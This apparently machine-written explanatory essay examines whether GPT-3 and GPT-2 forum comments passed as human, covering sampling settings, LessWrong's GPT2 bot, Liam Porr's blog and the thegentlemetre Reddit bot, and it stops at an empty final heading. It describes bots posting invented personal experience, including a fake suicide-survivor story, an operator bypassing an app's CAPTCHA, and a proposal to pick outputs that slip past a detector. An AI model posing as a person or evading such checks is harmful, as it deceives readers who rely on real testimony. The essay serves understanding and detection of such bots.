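# GPT-3 as a writer of forum comments: can language models pass as human contributors?

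## How GPT-3 writes a comment and what it means for one to pass

GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes a comment by making that prediction repeatedly. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and opened it to selected users in June. Within months people were posting its text on internet forums, sometimes without disclosing it. The practice began before GPT-3 and continued after it. In 2019 an account on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, posted comments from the smaller GPT-2. In 2024 and 2025 researchers ran accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview that posted machine-written text while appearing to be people. These cases raise two questions, which can have different answers for the same comment: whether readers think a person wrote it, and whether it adds anything to the discussion besides more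 text.

### The model and who could use it

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Most of GPT-3's training text came from a filtered crawl of the public web, and the rest from smaller collections that included books and English Wikipedia.

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and gave customers access through an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends in text and gets text back. It launched the API on 11 June 2020 and invited people to request a place in a private beta (OpenAI, 2020). According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, only qualified customers would get in, and Reddit, one of the largest forum companies, was among those that had piloted the service before launch. OpenAI warned that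 it would end access for spam, intentional deception and astroturfing (faking grass-roots support), so anyone running an undisclosed bot risked losing access.

OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until 18 November 2021, when it opened sign-up to all developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021). Anyone who posted GPT-3 comments in 2020 must therefore have been invited or used someone else's access. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, now runs on models several generations newer.

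### From thread to reply

In an invented thread on a household forum, the opening poster, who lives in a small flat and has a failing tumble dryer, asks whether a heat pump dryer is worth the money. One person has answered that theirs is cheap to run but takes nearly three hours to dry towels. To get GPT-3 to reply, an operator copies both comments and their usernames into the prompt (the text a model is given to continue or answer), then adds a new username and a colon. The prompt needs no instruction. On the web pages in GPT-3's training text, a username after two comments is usually followed by a third comment, so a third comment is the likely continuation.

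The layout of the prompt can change the kind of text GPT-3 writes. When Brown and colleagues gave it only the opening sentence of a news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. Putting three complete news articles before the sentence fixed this. A forum operator can similarly start the prompt with a few good comments from the forum. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further on a smaller set of texts, such as one forum's comments. It typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

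GPT-3 could process at most 2,048 tokens at a time, including the prompt and its reply. A token is a word or part of one, and Brown and colleagues put the average at about 0.7 words, so the limit was roughly 1,400 words. If a thread is too long to fit, the operator has to shorten it, and GPT-3 cannot take the omitted text into account when it replies.

Given the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes again. Suppose the reply so far is "We've had ours for" and only four words can follow, "two" with probability 40%, "three" with 30%, "a" with 20% and "eleven" with 10%. If the software draws "three", "years" becomes nearly certain in the next round. The software never goes back to change a word. It stops at a length limit or at a marker the operator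 has chosen, such as the start of the next username.

Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before each draw. The model first gives every token $l$ a raw score $u_l$, and *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) has the formula that turns scores into probabilities at temperature $t$:

$$p_l = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(u_{l'}/t)}$$

This amounts to raising each original probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling so that they add up to one. For the dryer comment:

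| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 53% | 40% | 33% |
| three | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| a | 13% | 20% | 23% |
| eleven | 3% | 10% | 16% |

At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely word, here "two". Lower temperatures give better text but less variety. A bot that posts at low temperature will therefore write sensible comments that resemble one another, and a reader who opens its account history may notice the similarity.

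Operators can also exclude unlikely words. *Decoding Decoded* (2024) describes two methods. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, "eleven" drops out and the model draws from the other three.

*Create completion*, OpenAI's reference page for this part of the API, describes a "best of" setting that generates several complete replies and returns the one with the highest log probability per token, meaning the one whose words were on average the most predictable. "We've had ours for two years and love it" would probably be chosen over "We've had ours for eleven years and the pump has died twice". The calculation doesn't measure whether a reply is true, is funny or answers the question. A separate setting returns several replies, and a person can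 choose among them by any standard they like.

### Fluent style and invented experience

"We've had ours for three years" reads the same as it would if a dryer owner had written it. But GPT-3 picked "three" by a weighted random draw, and another run could have produced "eleven."

Brown and colleagues produced an example by accident while testing whether GPT-3 could use a new word after a single definition. They told it that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, and it wrote, "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift." Neither the instrument nor the uncle exists, but the sentence uses the word well, since people talk about their instruments this way.

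GPT-3 could learn style from the roughly 300 billion tokens of text it trained on, because style is a property of text. It could learn whether a particular dryer copes with towels only if somebody had written that down. When it writes about its own dryer, there are no facts to get right, because it has no dryer. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that such models have no grounding in experience like video or physical interaction, and that the training objective weights every token equally, regardless of importance. Training therefore penalizes a wrong number of years no more than an equally improbable filler word.

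GPT-3 had some general knowledge. With some worked examples in the prompt and nothing to look things up in, it correctly answered 71% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia collection, but only 30% in Natural Questions, a harder set. So a reply in the dryer thread could well contain a true and useful fact about heat pumps. If substance means information, argument or experience that is new to the thread and useful to its readers, GPT-3 could supply some information and argument. It could only invent experience, unless the operator put a real one in the prompt for it to phrase.

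Inframethodology's *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?* has a longer demonstration that includes every prompt and output. Thomas Basbøll, the writing coach behind the blog, used a later GPT-3 model at temperature 0.77, with a best-of setting of 18, to build an essay about the sleep researcher Matthew Walker from a handful of his own key sentences. When he supplied a sentence about Walker's critics, the model added a paper in *Science* by Rosalind Doris, who as far as Basbøll could tell did not exist. He then asked whether it got enough sleep, and the reply was that it tried to get at least eight hours every night. A reader can search for the Doris paper and fail to find it, but has no way to look up the eight hours, or the dryer. Invented experience is easy to produce and very hard to disprove, which helps a generated comment pass and is a problem for a forum that depends on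 people telling each other what happened to them.

### Silence, blind tests and detectors

A comment passes when its readers think a person wrote it. But people use "pass" for quite different findings, and the evidence for them varies a lot in strength.

Passing often means only that the comment went up in a live thread and nobody objected. This is the weakest evidence, because most readers skim and move on without asking whether a machine wrote it. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people read the dryer comment, one in twenty suspects a machine, and one in twenty of those says so. About ten readers suspect a machine, but the chance that nobody posts an objection is still $(1 - 0.0025)^{200}$, or about 61%. People also write plenty of vague or slightly off-topic comments, so an odd reply has innocent explanations. An objection is better evidence than silence, but the person objecting may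 be wrong.

In a blind test, people judge texts without being told who or what wrote them. Brown and colleagues took 25 news headlines with their subtitles and showed around 80 Americans per model either the real article or a generated one, which they rated on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". A program picked the outputs so that no researcher could choose flattering ones, and a deliberately bad model served to check that participants were paying attention. Participants did little better than chance when judging the full GPT-3. This is much stronger evidence that GPT-3 can pass as human than a comment nobody challenged, but it covers only short news articles and members of the general public. Regulars of a small forum have more information to judge by when they read a reply to their own question, but they also have less reason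 to be suspicious, since nobody has told them that a machine might be involved.

The third finding is that a detector, software that estimates whether a text was written by a model, cannot distinguish the model's comments from human ones. Detectors and readers can disagree in either direction because they respond to different things. A reader may notice that the dryer's owner mentioned living in a student room two comments earlier. A detector can measure how predictable each word is. Low temperature and "best of" both make the words more predictable, so smooth prose that satisfies readers may be easy for software to flag. A detector's result also goes out of date quickly, because it applies only to one version of the software and the models available at the time.

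### What the poster contributes

In most forum cases a person stood between the model and the thread. Human selection, a person choosing which of several model outputs gets posted, has a simple arithmetic. One bit is the information in a single choice between two equal options. Going from 16 candidates to one takes four halvings, to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the choice contributes $\log_2(16) = 4$ bits that the model did not supply. (Sixteen was also the number of candidates behind each reply in the r/changemyview experiment.)

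Four bits of selection, enough to choose one comment from sixteen, can make GPT-3 look like a much better writer than it is. Suppose one in sixteen of its comments is good enough to pass with a forum's regulars. If the account's owner posts the first comment GPT-3 writes for each thread, about 6% pass. If the owner reads sixteen candidates for each thread, at least one will be good enough in $1 - (15/16)^{16}$ of threads, or about 64%, and the owner can post nothing in the others. The regulars then see an account with an almost clean record and can't tell it from one run by a far better model.

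Selection also adds up within a comment. Someone who builds a comment from four paragraphs, choosing the best of four versions each time, contributes two bits per paragraph, or eight in all. That is as much selection as picking one finished comment out of 256, but it requires reading only sixteen paragraphs. The essay *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, which does this accounting mainly for generated images, treats such figures as upper bounds because many choices are predictable. If three of the four versions are gibberish, anybody would take the fourth, so the choice carries few of the poster's own ideas, though the model still shouldn't get credit for avoiding the gibberish.

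Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten disagreed about how to count the selection behind a GPT-3 imitation of a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. One complained of not being told how much selection was involved, and another answered that the story's maker, who goes by Janus, usually gives the number of bits. A third objected that this count misses abandoned branches, because a person may reach a decent text with 4 bits, try hundreds of alternatives, and go back to the first. Someone replied that the count did cover the process. The objection has some force for forum comments, where the number that matters is how many outputs the poster looked at, and usually only the poster knows it. A count of candidates also leaves out editing. Basbøll, for example, cut repetitions and merged paragraphs between prompts.

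Having to rely on a person also limited how much a bot could post. Brown and colleagues pointed out that even a disinformation bot whose output was reliable 99% of the time would need someone to filter out the other 1%.

### Karma

Many accounts of machine-written comments report karma, a forum's running score of the votes a user's posts and comments receive. The votes come from real readers who didn't know they were judging a machine, but karma is a rough measure of quality. Early comments in a busy thread get more votes than better ones posted six hours later. People also vote for jokes and for views they already hold. A score of 2 may mean two upvotes, or thirty upvotes and twenty-eight downvotes.

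Votes are also a poor check on the personal experience GPT-3 had to invent. A voter who likes the story of the eleven-year-old dryer is rewarding it for sounding like real experience and can't find out whether the story is true. Karma totals mislead too, because they grow with the number and length of comments, whatever those comments contribute. An account that posts 500 forgettable replies averaging 2 points earns 1,000 karma, while a person who writes twenty careful ones at 30 points each earns 600.

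## The GPT2 account on LessWrong and the forum's debate about GPT-3 comments

On 1 April 2019, more than a year before GPT-3, the LessWrong team put a bot on the forum as an April Fools' joke. The account, named GPT2 after the model that wrote its comments, replied to almost every new comment. The team had fine-tuned the model on past forum comments with enough karma. The training data had no usernames, so the model could not learn how any particular member writes.

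Nobody filtered the GPT2 account's comments before they were posted, so all its failures were public. The account is therefore a fairer sample of its model's writing than most of the GPT-3 text people showcased a year later.

Some of the account's short comments could have come from a polite newcomer ("You've covered a lot of things in my writing and I enjoy this"). The longer ones became repetitive or contradicted themselves. A comment about writing articles repeated the phrase "the links to the About page" about ten times. Another described *The Procrastination Equation*, a real book, as both "not interesting at all" and an interesting read in the same sentence. The account also mentioned being a slow reader and having been a teenager, and it reproduced the standing notice from the top of the forum's open threads, including the rule that they start on a Monday.

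Staying in character as moderators, the team published a warning that quoted one of the account's comments, which called somebody's post "pretty terrible" and told them to move it to Discussion, a section of the forum's old version. When the comments did not improve, the team announced a ban of 364 days, until 1 April 2020, and a "death penalty", meaning they would shut off the bot's cloud server. They reported that the account had made 131 comments with an average score of −4.4, or about −576 points in all.

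The average score of −4.4 is a poor measure of how good the text was. Voters could see the name GPT2 above every comment. LessWrong also gives more weight to votes from members with more karma, so the average may reflect only two or three voters per comment. Voters were harsher where the bot was the topic. Its fourteen replies under the moderators' warning scored between −3 and −16, with an average of about −9, though the text is no worse than in its other comments, so people were partly downvoting the bot's presence.

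### Readers who suspected a person

Several readers thought a person was writing the GPT2 account's comments. One was disappointed, having hoped for real samples from GPT-2-small, the only version OpenAI had released by then. Someone else objected that the replies arrived within about five seconds, too fast for anyone to type them.

The best evidence for a human author came from a member called gjm, who remembered a comment with points numbered from 1 to 25 in the right order, which was surprising because GPT-2 was known to count badly. Another reader pointed out that the forum's software puts numbered lists in order whatever numerals the writer types, and a screenshot of the model's raw output confirmed this explanation for a different list. gjm looked for the list of 25, could not find it, and apologised for probably misremembering.

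The account passed as human with some LessWrong regulars, who took it for a person imitating a machine. It was April Fools' Day and they were looking for a trick, and the comments were better than they thought GPT-2 could write. One reader said a human author would impress them more, since they could not write such plausible GPT-like text that quickly themselves. Another proposed the "Gnirut Test" (Turing backwards), in which a person has to pass for a bot.

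One member quoted the writer Sarah Constantin, who had found that GPT-2's text flows naturally for anyone who is only skimming for style and evocative words.

Readers repeatedly complained about the number of comments. One wrote that GPT2 posted so much that it drowned out everything else, and another had found the account funny at first but irritating after a while. The LessWrong team added a setting that hid its comments. Someone asked why this wasn't a general blacklist, and GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, soon had an "Ignore User" button that collapses the comments of any account the reader picks. One member wanted all of GPT2's comments deleted, while another wanted to keep them as an example and a warning.

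### Two proposals for a better bot

Under the announcement of the ban, readers suggested improvements to the bot. One proposed training it on the votes its comments received, so that it could learn which comments to answer. Another noted that the account had posted too fast for this, writing the next dozen comments before anyone had judged the last.

A member of the team replied that one day of votes would hardly make a dent in a model trained on the whole archive. But votes might help in another way, because there are two ways of measuring how closely a bot's comments match people's, and they can disagree. Let $P$ be the distribution of replies that people write and $Q$ the distribution that the bot writes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

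$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Ordinary training reduces this number. The sum weights each reply by how often people write it, so the bot gets a large penalty for missing something people say and a very small one for producing nonsense that people never write. If $P$ and $Q$ are swapped, the sum weights each reply by how often the bot writes it, and the penalty for nonsense becomes large.

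As an illustration, suppose that 49.5% of people's replies on a forum agree with the comment above, 49.5% object to it and 1% are gibberish. Two bots try to match them:

| | Agrees | Objects | Gibberish | $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ | $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot A | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| Bot B | 98% | 1% | 1% | 2.30 | 0.91 |

On the measure used in ordinary training, where lower is better, bot A scores much lower than bot B, even though nearly a third of what it posts is gibberish. When the distributions are swapped, bot B scores lower, even though it agrees with everybody. The GPT2 account looked a lot like bot A.

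Votes carry information about the swapped measure because readers cast them on what the bot has actually written. The team member mentioned that Geoffrey Irving, then a researcher at OpenAI, was interested in methods of this kind, and guessed that it would be better than using karma to show people two replies to the same comment, ask which is more normal, and train a second model to predict their answers. Because both replies answer the same comment, neither benefits from being in a busier thread. OpenAI later tuned ChatGPT in much this way, using people's rankings of alternative answers.

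The other proposal was half a joke. A reader suggested that by the following year somebody would have trained a model to tell GPT's comments from people's. The bot could then write 50 replies to every comment and post the one that this model rated least like GPT. Choosing one of 50 is about 5.6 bits of selection, compared with 4 bits when a person picks from sixteen, and nobody has to read the candidates. But the filter selects only for sounding human, so a rude reply with a typo and an invented anecdote might well beat a careful one.

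### How a forum could defend itself against GPT-3

In 2020, while OpenAI still limited who could use GPT-3, a LessWrong member asked how forums like theirs would cope with it. GPT-3 seemed able to write comments that were hard to identify as spam, and the member expected other companies to sell similar models to anyone soon.

One person argued that LessWrong had little to fear because its readers judge comments by their quality. They would downvote bad machine-written comments, and good ones would be welcome. The same person thought product reviews were more at risk, and this contrast is the strongest part of the argument. A review is worth something only if the reviewer has used the product, which the reader cannot check. Readers can judge an argument about decision theory from the text alone, whoever wrote it, but the thread about the tumble dryer is closer to a review.

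The GPT2 account had already tested this defence, in a way. Readers voted correctly on its comments but still got sick of them, because someone has to read a comment before its score can fall. Suppose five readers each spend 50 seconds on a comment before its score is low enough to warn off the others. For 131 comments, that is about nine hours of reading, while each reply takes a few seconds to compute. *llm acceptable use policy*, a later text on the writer Gwern Branwen's site, raises a related objection. Its author is happy for people to use models to become better writers, and for readers to vote on openly posted experiments, but not for people to slip in model output as an inferior substitute for their own work.

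Votes can also be manipulated, since they work as a defence only while most voters are separate people. Some years later, a newcomer to LessWrong worried that one person with a model could run any number of accounts that criticise every post on a given subject, creating a false majority. LessWrong has had serious trouble with sockpuppets, several accounts run by one person, even without language models.

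In a second answer, someone speaking for the forum's moderators said they already turned away many well-meaning newcomers who were confused about what LessWrong was for and wrote only mostly coherent sentences. This person expected unmodified GPT-3 to produce more comments of that kind, which the existing process could handle, but thought fine-tuned versions might be good enough to cause problems even for LessWrong, and also worried about the next generation of GPT.

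Those limits were well placed. GPT2 had been fine-tuned on the forum but was too small to stay coherent, while GPT-3 was coherent but did not reproduce the forum's habits. Filtering out incoherent comments stops working once a model can do both, as later models could without any fine-tuning. LessWrong now tells its members not to submit unedited or lightly edited model output. One defender of this strict rule predicted that without it the platform would quickly collapse or need drastic changes to its voting to cope with a wave of slop, a much less welcoming view than the earlier "then great".

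The member who had asked the question was more worried about borderline comments, some of them carrying links. Search engines rank pages partly by how many others link to them, so a spammer can benefit from a dull comment with a link even if it persuades no one, as long as nobody removes it. Someone replied that readers soon downvote irrelevant links, and that a real flood would call for harder sign-up and restrictions on new accounts. That is probably true of irrelevant links, but a relevant-looking link in a tolerably good answer is harder to deal with, and GPT-3 made such comments easy to produce.

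Commenters also argued about whether any of this was new. One argument was that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs from signing up, were probably useless already, and that a spammer could always pay poor people very little to copy and paste all day. The counterargument was that even the worst-paid worker costs far more per comment than a program does, so full automation is scarier than semi-automation, however well the latter works. This seems right to me only for large attacks, and a forum the size of LessWrong might never attract one.

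The last proposal was to use language models as moderators. The forum would ask GPT whether each comment was high-quality and whether a machine wrote it, then act on the answers. Reading time is the first limit human moderators reach, and a model can read comments as fast as a spammer can post them. The model wouldn't need to ban anyone, since it could just flag comments for the moderators to check.

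Those are separate questions, and it is easy to get authorship wrong when most comments are human. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 comments a day and machines write 20 of them. A model that catches 90% of the machine comments and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones will flag 18 machine comments and 49 human ones, so nearly three-quarters of the comments it flags are human. The joke from 2019 is relevant here too, because a spammer who gets hold of the forum's filter, or builds something similar, can run 50 candidates through it and post the one that gets the cleanest result. Judging only quality avoids both problems but lets in any bot that writes well enough, which the person who wrote "then great" would not have minded.

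*Autoregressive Propaganda*, a LessWrong post that contributed to the debate, has a first half written by a human and a second half written by GPT-3. The human half suggests verifying people's real-world identities or, more easily, accepting that comment sections are already a cesspool and using the methods that work on human trolls. GPT-3's half advises readers to flag automated comments and complain to the companies that deploy bots. Its links are all broken because GPT-3 made them up.

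### A month of karma

One member proposed setting up a GPT-3 bot to respond to every new LessWrong post and checking its karma after a month. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on LessWrong or on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site for people interested in doing good efficiently.

A fair test of the bot's karma would have compared its average per comment with the average for people who commented on the same posts at about the same time, since karma totals grow with the number of comments. The operator would also have had to post everything the model wrote, because votes on selected or edited output partly reflect the human's work. In one LessWrong post from the GPT-3 period, a member had the model write sample articles and explained that the output was often highly curated and sometimes stitched together from several attempts. Even so, one reader thought each article was recognizable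 as garbage within a paragraph or two, while another had to ask whether GPT-3 had written a paragraph praising GPT-3's talent for titles, which it had.

The hardest choice is whether to label the bot's comments. If they are labelled, the votes partly reflect what people think of bots, as they did for GPT2, but leaving them unlabelled wastes the effort of everyone who writes a thoughtful reply, because they aren't replying to a person.

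The closest thing to the experiment was gpt4_summaries, a labelled LessWrong account from the time of GPT-4. It posted summaries of other people's posts and asked readers to vote on each one in two ways, "Overall" for whether it was useful or harmful and "Agreement" for whether it was correct. This is a better design than plain karma, since a summary can be accurate but useless. Each summary also had a section for its own factual mistakes, which regularly listed none. The person running the account was more critical, and conceded that one summary was probably especially bad because the model had not seen the post's images and the post covered several topics. The operator does not seem to have published a tally of the votes.

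On the Effective Altruism Forum, the team runs SummaryBot, which posts an executive summary and a list of key points under members' posts, with a note that the comment is auto-generated and an invitation to point out errors. It has lasted for years, while the GPT2 account lasted a day. It comments predictably, once per post, and readers who don't want a summary know to scroll past. In its one recorded conversation, under a post arguing that AI systems are not software, somebody evidently asked for its own view, and it answered that it would classify itself "as an AI system rather than software".

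Another project went further towards a bot that could write like the forum's members. Its developer trained a GPT model on Effective Altruism Forum posts and presented it there, explaining that one goal was to make effective altruism easier to understand through an interactive model. Commenters found its output impressive but were mostly worried about it. One accepted that forums would fill up with bots anyway, but asked whether the project was speeding that up. Another pointed to the risk of automated persuasion and wanted the developer to explain in writing how the project was supposed to do good before publishing more results.

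The second critic also made the best case for the model. People could prompt it for a draft and revise the result, which would save time and let them explore more ideas. But it would probably repeat what the forum had already published, and reason less well. Repetition is a natural worry about any model trained on a forum's archive, since the forum's regulars have already read it. The discussion stayed hypothetical because the commenters were judging a demonstration, not comments in their own threads.

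Running the month-long test on the EA Forum today without telling people would break its rules. Under the forum's guidance on language models, a user who tried to improve their reputation by feeding popular posts to a model and asking it for thoughtful replies would be banned for spam.

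## GPT-3 text on Hacker News and AskReddit in 2020

LessWrong's GPT2 account had the model's name above every comment, so readers knew they were voting on a model's writing. In the summer and autumn of 2020, two people showed GPT-3's writing to much larger audiences without saying that a model had written it. Liam Porr, a student, published it on a self-help blog and admitted this after about two weeks. The other person, who stayed anonymous, used GPT-3 to answer questions on Reddit. Both used someone else's access to GPT-3.

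### The Adolos blog

Porr was studying computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and a PhD student with GPT-3 access ran his prompts for him. The Verge's *A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts* reports that Porr supplied a headline and an introduction, GPT-3 returned a few versions of the article, and he pasted one into the blog with very little editing. His few corrections included a Bob Dylan quotation that GPT-3 had attributed to Emerson. He signed the posts Adolos, and chose self-help as the subject because he thought GPT-3 was good at emotional language and bad at logic.

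Porr's post "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking" reached number one on Hacker News, a forum where people, many of them programmers, submit, vote on and discuss links. It received 198 points and 71 comments. Porr counted 26,000 visitors and 60 subscribers, and reported that only one person had written to ask whether GPT-3 was the author. A few commenters on Hacker News also guessed that GPT-3 had written it, and other readers downvoted them.

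Porr concluded that people had enjoyed the writing enough to vote it above dozens of human articles. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) gives a less flattering explanation, based on the discussion. People approved of the article's points in only one of the 22 comment threads under the link. In most of the others, people described their own trouble being productive, and some argued about the title, which Porr had written.

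Hacker News readers can upvote a link from the front page without opening it, so someone who wanted to discuss overthinking could vote for the title and go straight to the comments without reading any of GPT-3's text. The 198 points are therefore mostly evidence about Porr's title. Choosing one of, say, four versions of the article is only two bits of selection, but that figure leaves out the title and introduction, which readers saw first.

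Another blogger tried roughly the opposite, writing the posts and having GPT-3 write the titles. In about three years of submitting links to Hacker News, this person had never got more than one point. The first post with a GPT-3 title got 229 points and 126 comments. This wasn't a controlled test, since the posts differed as well as the titles, but it suggests that much of a Hacker News score can come from the title.

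Porr's 26,000 visitors had also seen only the title when they clicked. About one in 430 of them (60 people) subscribed, which people usually do after some reading. The rest of the blog drew little interest. In its archive, which Porr (2020) later renamed *Nothing but Words*, the five posts from 26 July to 1 August have 16 likes in total. The post of 3 August, whose title mentions GPT-3, has 17.

The downvotes on people who correctly guessed that the article was machine-written are not clear evidence that it passed as human, because a reader can downvote an accusation for being rude without having any opinion on whether it is true. TechTalks thought the downvotes were a natural reaction from readers who were enjoying the discussion and wanted it to stay polite and on topic. Hacker News also fades the text of downvoted comments, so later visitors were less likely to see that anyone had suspected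 a machine.

TechTalks suspected that Porr had helped more than he admitted, partly because a later post contained the sentence "Since I've started this blog I've overcome one plateau after another." It argued that GPT-3 had no information that the text was for a blog, so Porr would have needed extraordinary luck to get that sentence. This argument is weak because bloggers often write such sentences, and an introduction that reads like the start of a blog post is enough to make one likely. A better sign of machine writing in the same post is that the narrator describes a friend's time in Marine boot camp and soon afterward remembers his own.

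After Porr confessed, one reader wondered whether he had written the overthinking article himself and was now watching people argue about GPT-3. Some LessWrong regulars had similarly suspected a person behind the GPT2 account. TechTalks found the article, which drew nearly all of the blog's visitors, visibly better than the others there. It wanted Porr to publish his settings and full introductions so that someone with access to GPT-3 could rerun the prompts. Without those details, nobody can tell how typical the article was of GPT-3's output.

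*Content authored by ChatGPT front pages* describes a similar article that readers caught after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The article, on the "creator economy", reached the front page of Hacker News and started a healthy discussion, again on a subject that many readers already cared about. Then someone remarked that the prose was stilted and repetitive, someone else ran it through a detector, and the person who had posted it admitted that ChatGPT wrote it. By then far more people had read machine-written prose and knew what to look for.

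### Long answers on AskReddit

The Reddit case is better evidence on whether GPT-3 can pass as human, because people replied to GPT-3's text itself. In late September and early October 2020, an account called thegentlemetre answered questions on AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million members where most questions invite a story or an opinion. According to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*, the account also posted on AskScience.

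The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reported that the account posted once a minute for over a week. It can't have kept up that pace, which would have produced 10,080 comments in seven days, because news reports mention hundreds. Six hundred comments at one a minute would take ten hours, so the account probably posted in bursts. Gizmodo noted that some of its long replies appeared within a minute of the question. Typing a 200-word answer at 40 words a minute takes about five minutes, even for someone who already knows what to write.

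Some of the answers were odd. When somebody asked what people had recently bought to keep up with the Joneses, the reply began, "There is no such thing as Jones, there are only humans." Asked what scared people more than dying, the account answered that nothing really did, then said it might be scared of "the uncertainty of fear itself". These answers sound like a Reddit user trying to be profound, and such a user would not stand out on a forum of that size.

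The Next Web objected that some answers promoted conspiracy theories. Gizmodo reprinted one such answer, a reply to someone who wanted a story that would keep everybody awake. The bot promised a story, then wrote that the Illuminati were not human and had controlled humanity since the beginning of time. Gizmodo's writer could easily have believed that an average Reddit user wrote it. The reply isn't bad as an answer to a request for something frightening, and a reader would have little reason to ask whether the writer believed it. Readers would have more reason to ask if the same six short paragraphs appeared under a question about who runs the government, but the bot had no way to take that into account.

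### How Philip Winston and others traced it

In a post that has since disappeared, a Reddit user asked how another user was writing "so many large, deep posts so rapidly". Philip Winston, a software engineer, came across the post and read through the account's comments, which reminded him of text he had seen from GPT-3.

The account posted too fast for a person typing, but a bot without a language model could have been just as fast by reposting old answers from elsewhere on the web. Winston found no copied text, according to *A bot fools humans on Reddit*, a Physics Forums thread about his investigation. That left a program that wrote new text, and in 2020 very few programs could write this well. Winston commented that "no machine could have written these even a few years ago".

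He took his theory to r/GPT3, a Reddit forum about the model. A user called Wiskkey noticed that the answers had the same structure as the output of Philosopher AI, an app by the developer Murat Ayfer that used GPT-3 to answer philosophical questions. *A GPT-3 bot posted comments on Reddit all week and users approved* (Griffin, 2020) gives an example of such a question, which is whether quantum mechanics still manifests classical reality when a tree falls in the woods unobserved. The app let the public generate GPT-3 text without an invitation from OpenAI.

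There were two more specific clues. Philosopher AI cut its answers off at six paragraphs, and thegentlemetre's answers tended to be six paragraphs long, a length hardly anyone would write hundreds of times in a week. The speaker label "Phil. AI:" also appeared twice in the middle of a paragraph, in a comment on why H. P. Lovecraft's sea monster Cthulhu would make the perfect monster.

The label probably came from the app's prompt. Developers often ended a prompt with a speaker's name and a colon, like the username at the end of the copied dryer thread, and GPT-3 sometimes wrote the name again partway through its answer. Neither the app nor the person running the account removed it, which also suggests nobody was reading the comments before they went up.

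Wiskkey told Ayfer, who confirmed that the text had come from his app. "The bot detection seems to be broken," he wrote, and promised to fix it immediately. Ayfer's confirmation is much stronger evidence than the resemblance in style, since he could check what his own service had produced. He later told Gizmodo that the user had reverse-engineered the iPhone version of Philosopher AI to skip its CAPTCHA and send it questions automatically, which Ayfer did not allow. After he blocked this access, the long answers stopped.

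OpenAI's threat to cut off customers who deceived people had little force against thegentlemetre's operator, who used GPT-3 through Ayfer's app and had no OpenAI account at stake. Ayfer risked losing access, as did the PhD student who shared access with Porr before OpenAI had approved Porr's own application. Porr told a reporter that OpenAI might be upset with him.

The bot was much easier to trace because few apps gave the public GPT-3 text in October 2020. Someone who knew those apps could recognise the right one, and its developer could switch the bot off. Anyone can now download a capable language model and run it on their own hardware, in which case there is no developer for someone like Wiskkey to contact.

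The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, lists Ayfer and OpenAI as the bot's alleged developers and its deployer as "unknown". Gizmodo noticed that the account posted two one-sentence replies a couple of days after Ayfer's repair. One told a user who thought the bot would do less well on a forum for adults, "You're probably right." Gizmodo guessed that the operator was now typing by hand.

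### The comment about suicidal thoughts

On AskReddit, someone asked formerly suicidal people for advice. In about 200 words, thegentlemetre replied that it had felt like killing itself many times but that its parents had kept it from doing so. It also credited its teachers and its friends, who it said had cheered it up without knowing about its depression. The comment had 157 upvotes and several heartfelt replies when The Next Web reported on it.

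The comment makes nearly the same point three times. The parents, the teachers and the friends were all "always there", and the writer says it would probably be dead without the teachers, then says the same of the friends. It names no one and describes no specific event. Readers would find this empty in an answer about heat pumps, but in a thread about suicide they expect people to be vague about painful memories, and repetition can sound like emotion, so they were unlikely to ask for details.

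The sincere replies are some of the best evidence from 2020 that a GPT-3 comment passed as human with the people it addressed, because a person who writes kindly to a survivor almost certainly believes there is one. They are much better evidence than the 157 upvotes, which take a second each to give, or the lack of objections from other readers. Someone who wrongly accused a commenter on Hacker News lost a few points, but a wrong accusation here could have hurt a person who had nearly died by telling them they sounded like a machine. Readers with doubts therefore had a strong reason not to voice them, so the lack of objections in that thread is even weaker evidence than usual of how many readers believed the story.

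The 157 upvotes can't show how powerful such a bot could be in influencing opinions at scale, though Griffin took them as a sign of it. Nobody in the thread was arguing against having supportive parents, and an upvote under a story like this mostly expresses sympathy. A few years later, researchers tried to measure persuasion directly on r/changemyview, with bots that also invented personal histories.

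The comment's advice, as far as it has any, is to lean on parents, teachers and friends, which is harmless, and someone may have taken comfort from it. But the question was addressed to people who had been suicidal because the person asking wanted to know what had helped them, and the comment could not give readers the real experience they thought they were getting. Readers of a thread like that roughly count how often each kind of help comes up, and if several survivors mention a teacher, a reader may decide to talk to one. An invented survivor looks the same as the real ones and changes that count.

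The account's most popular comment was a story about a colony of people living in elevator shafts, which The Independent listed among the comments that scored in the hundreds. If readers took it as fiction, it is the clearest case of the bot contributing something, since writing a good story doesn't require having lived it. If they took it as a true account of homeless people, the objection to the suicide answer applies too.

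### A few hits out of hundreds

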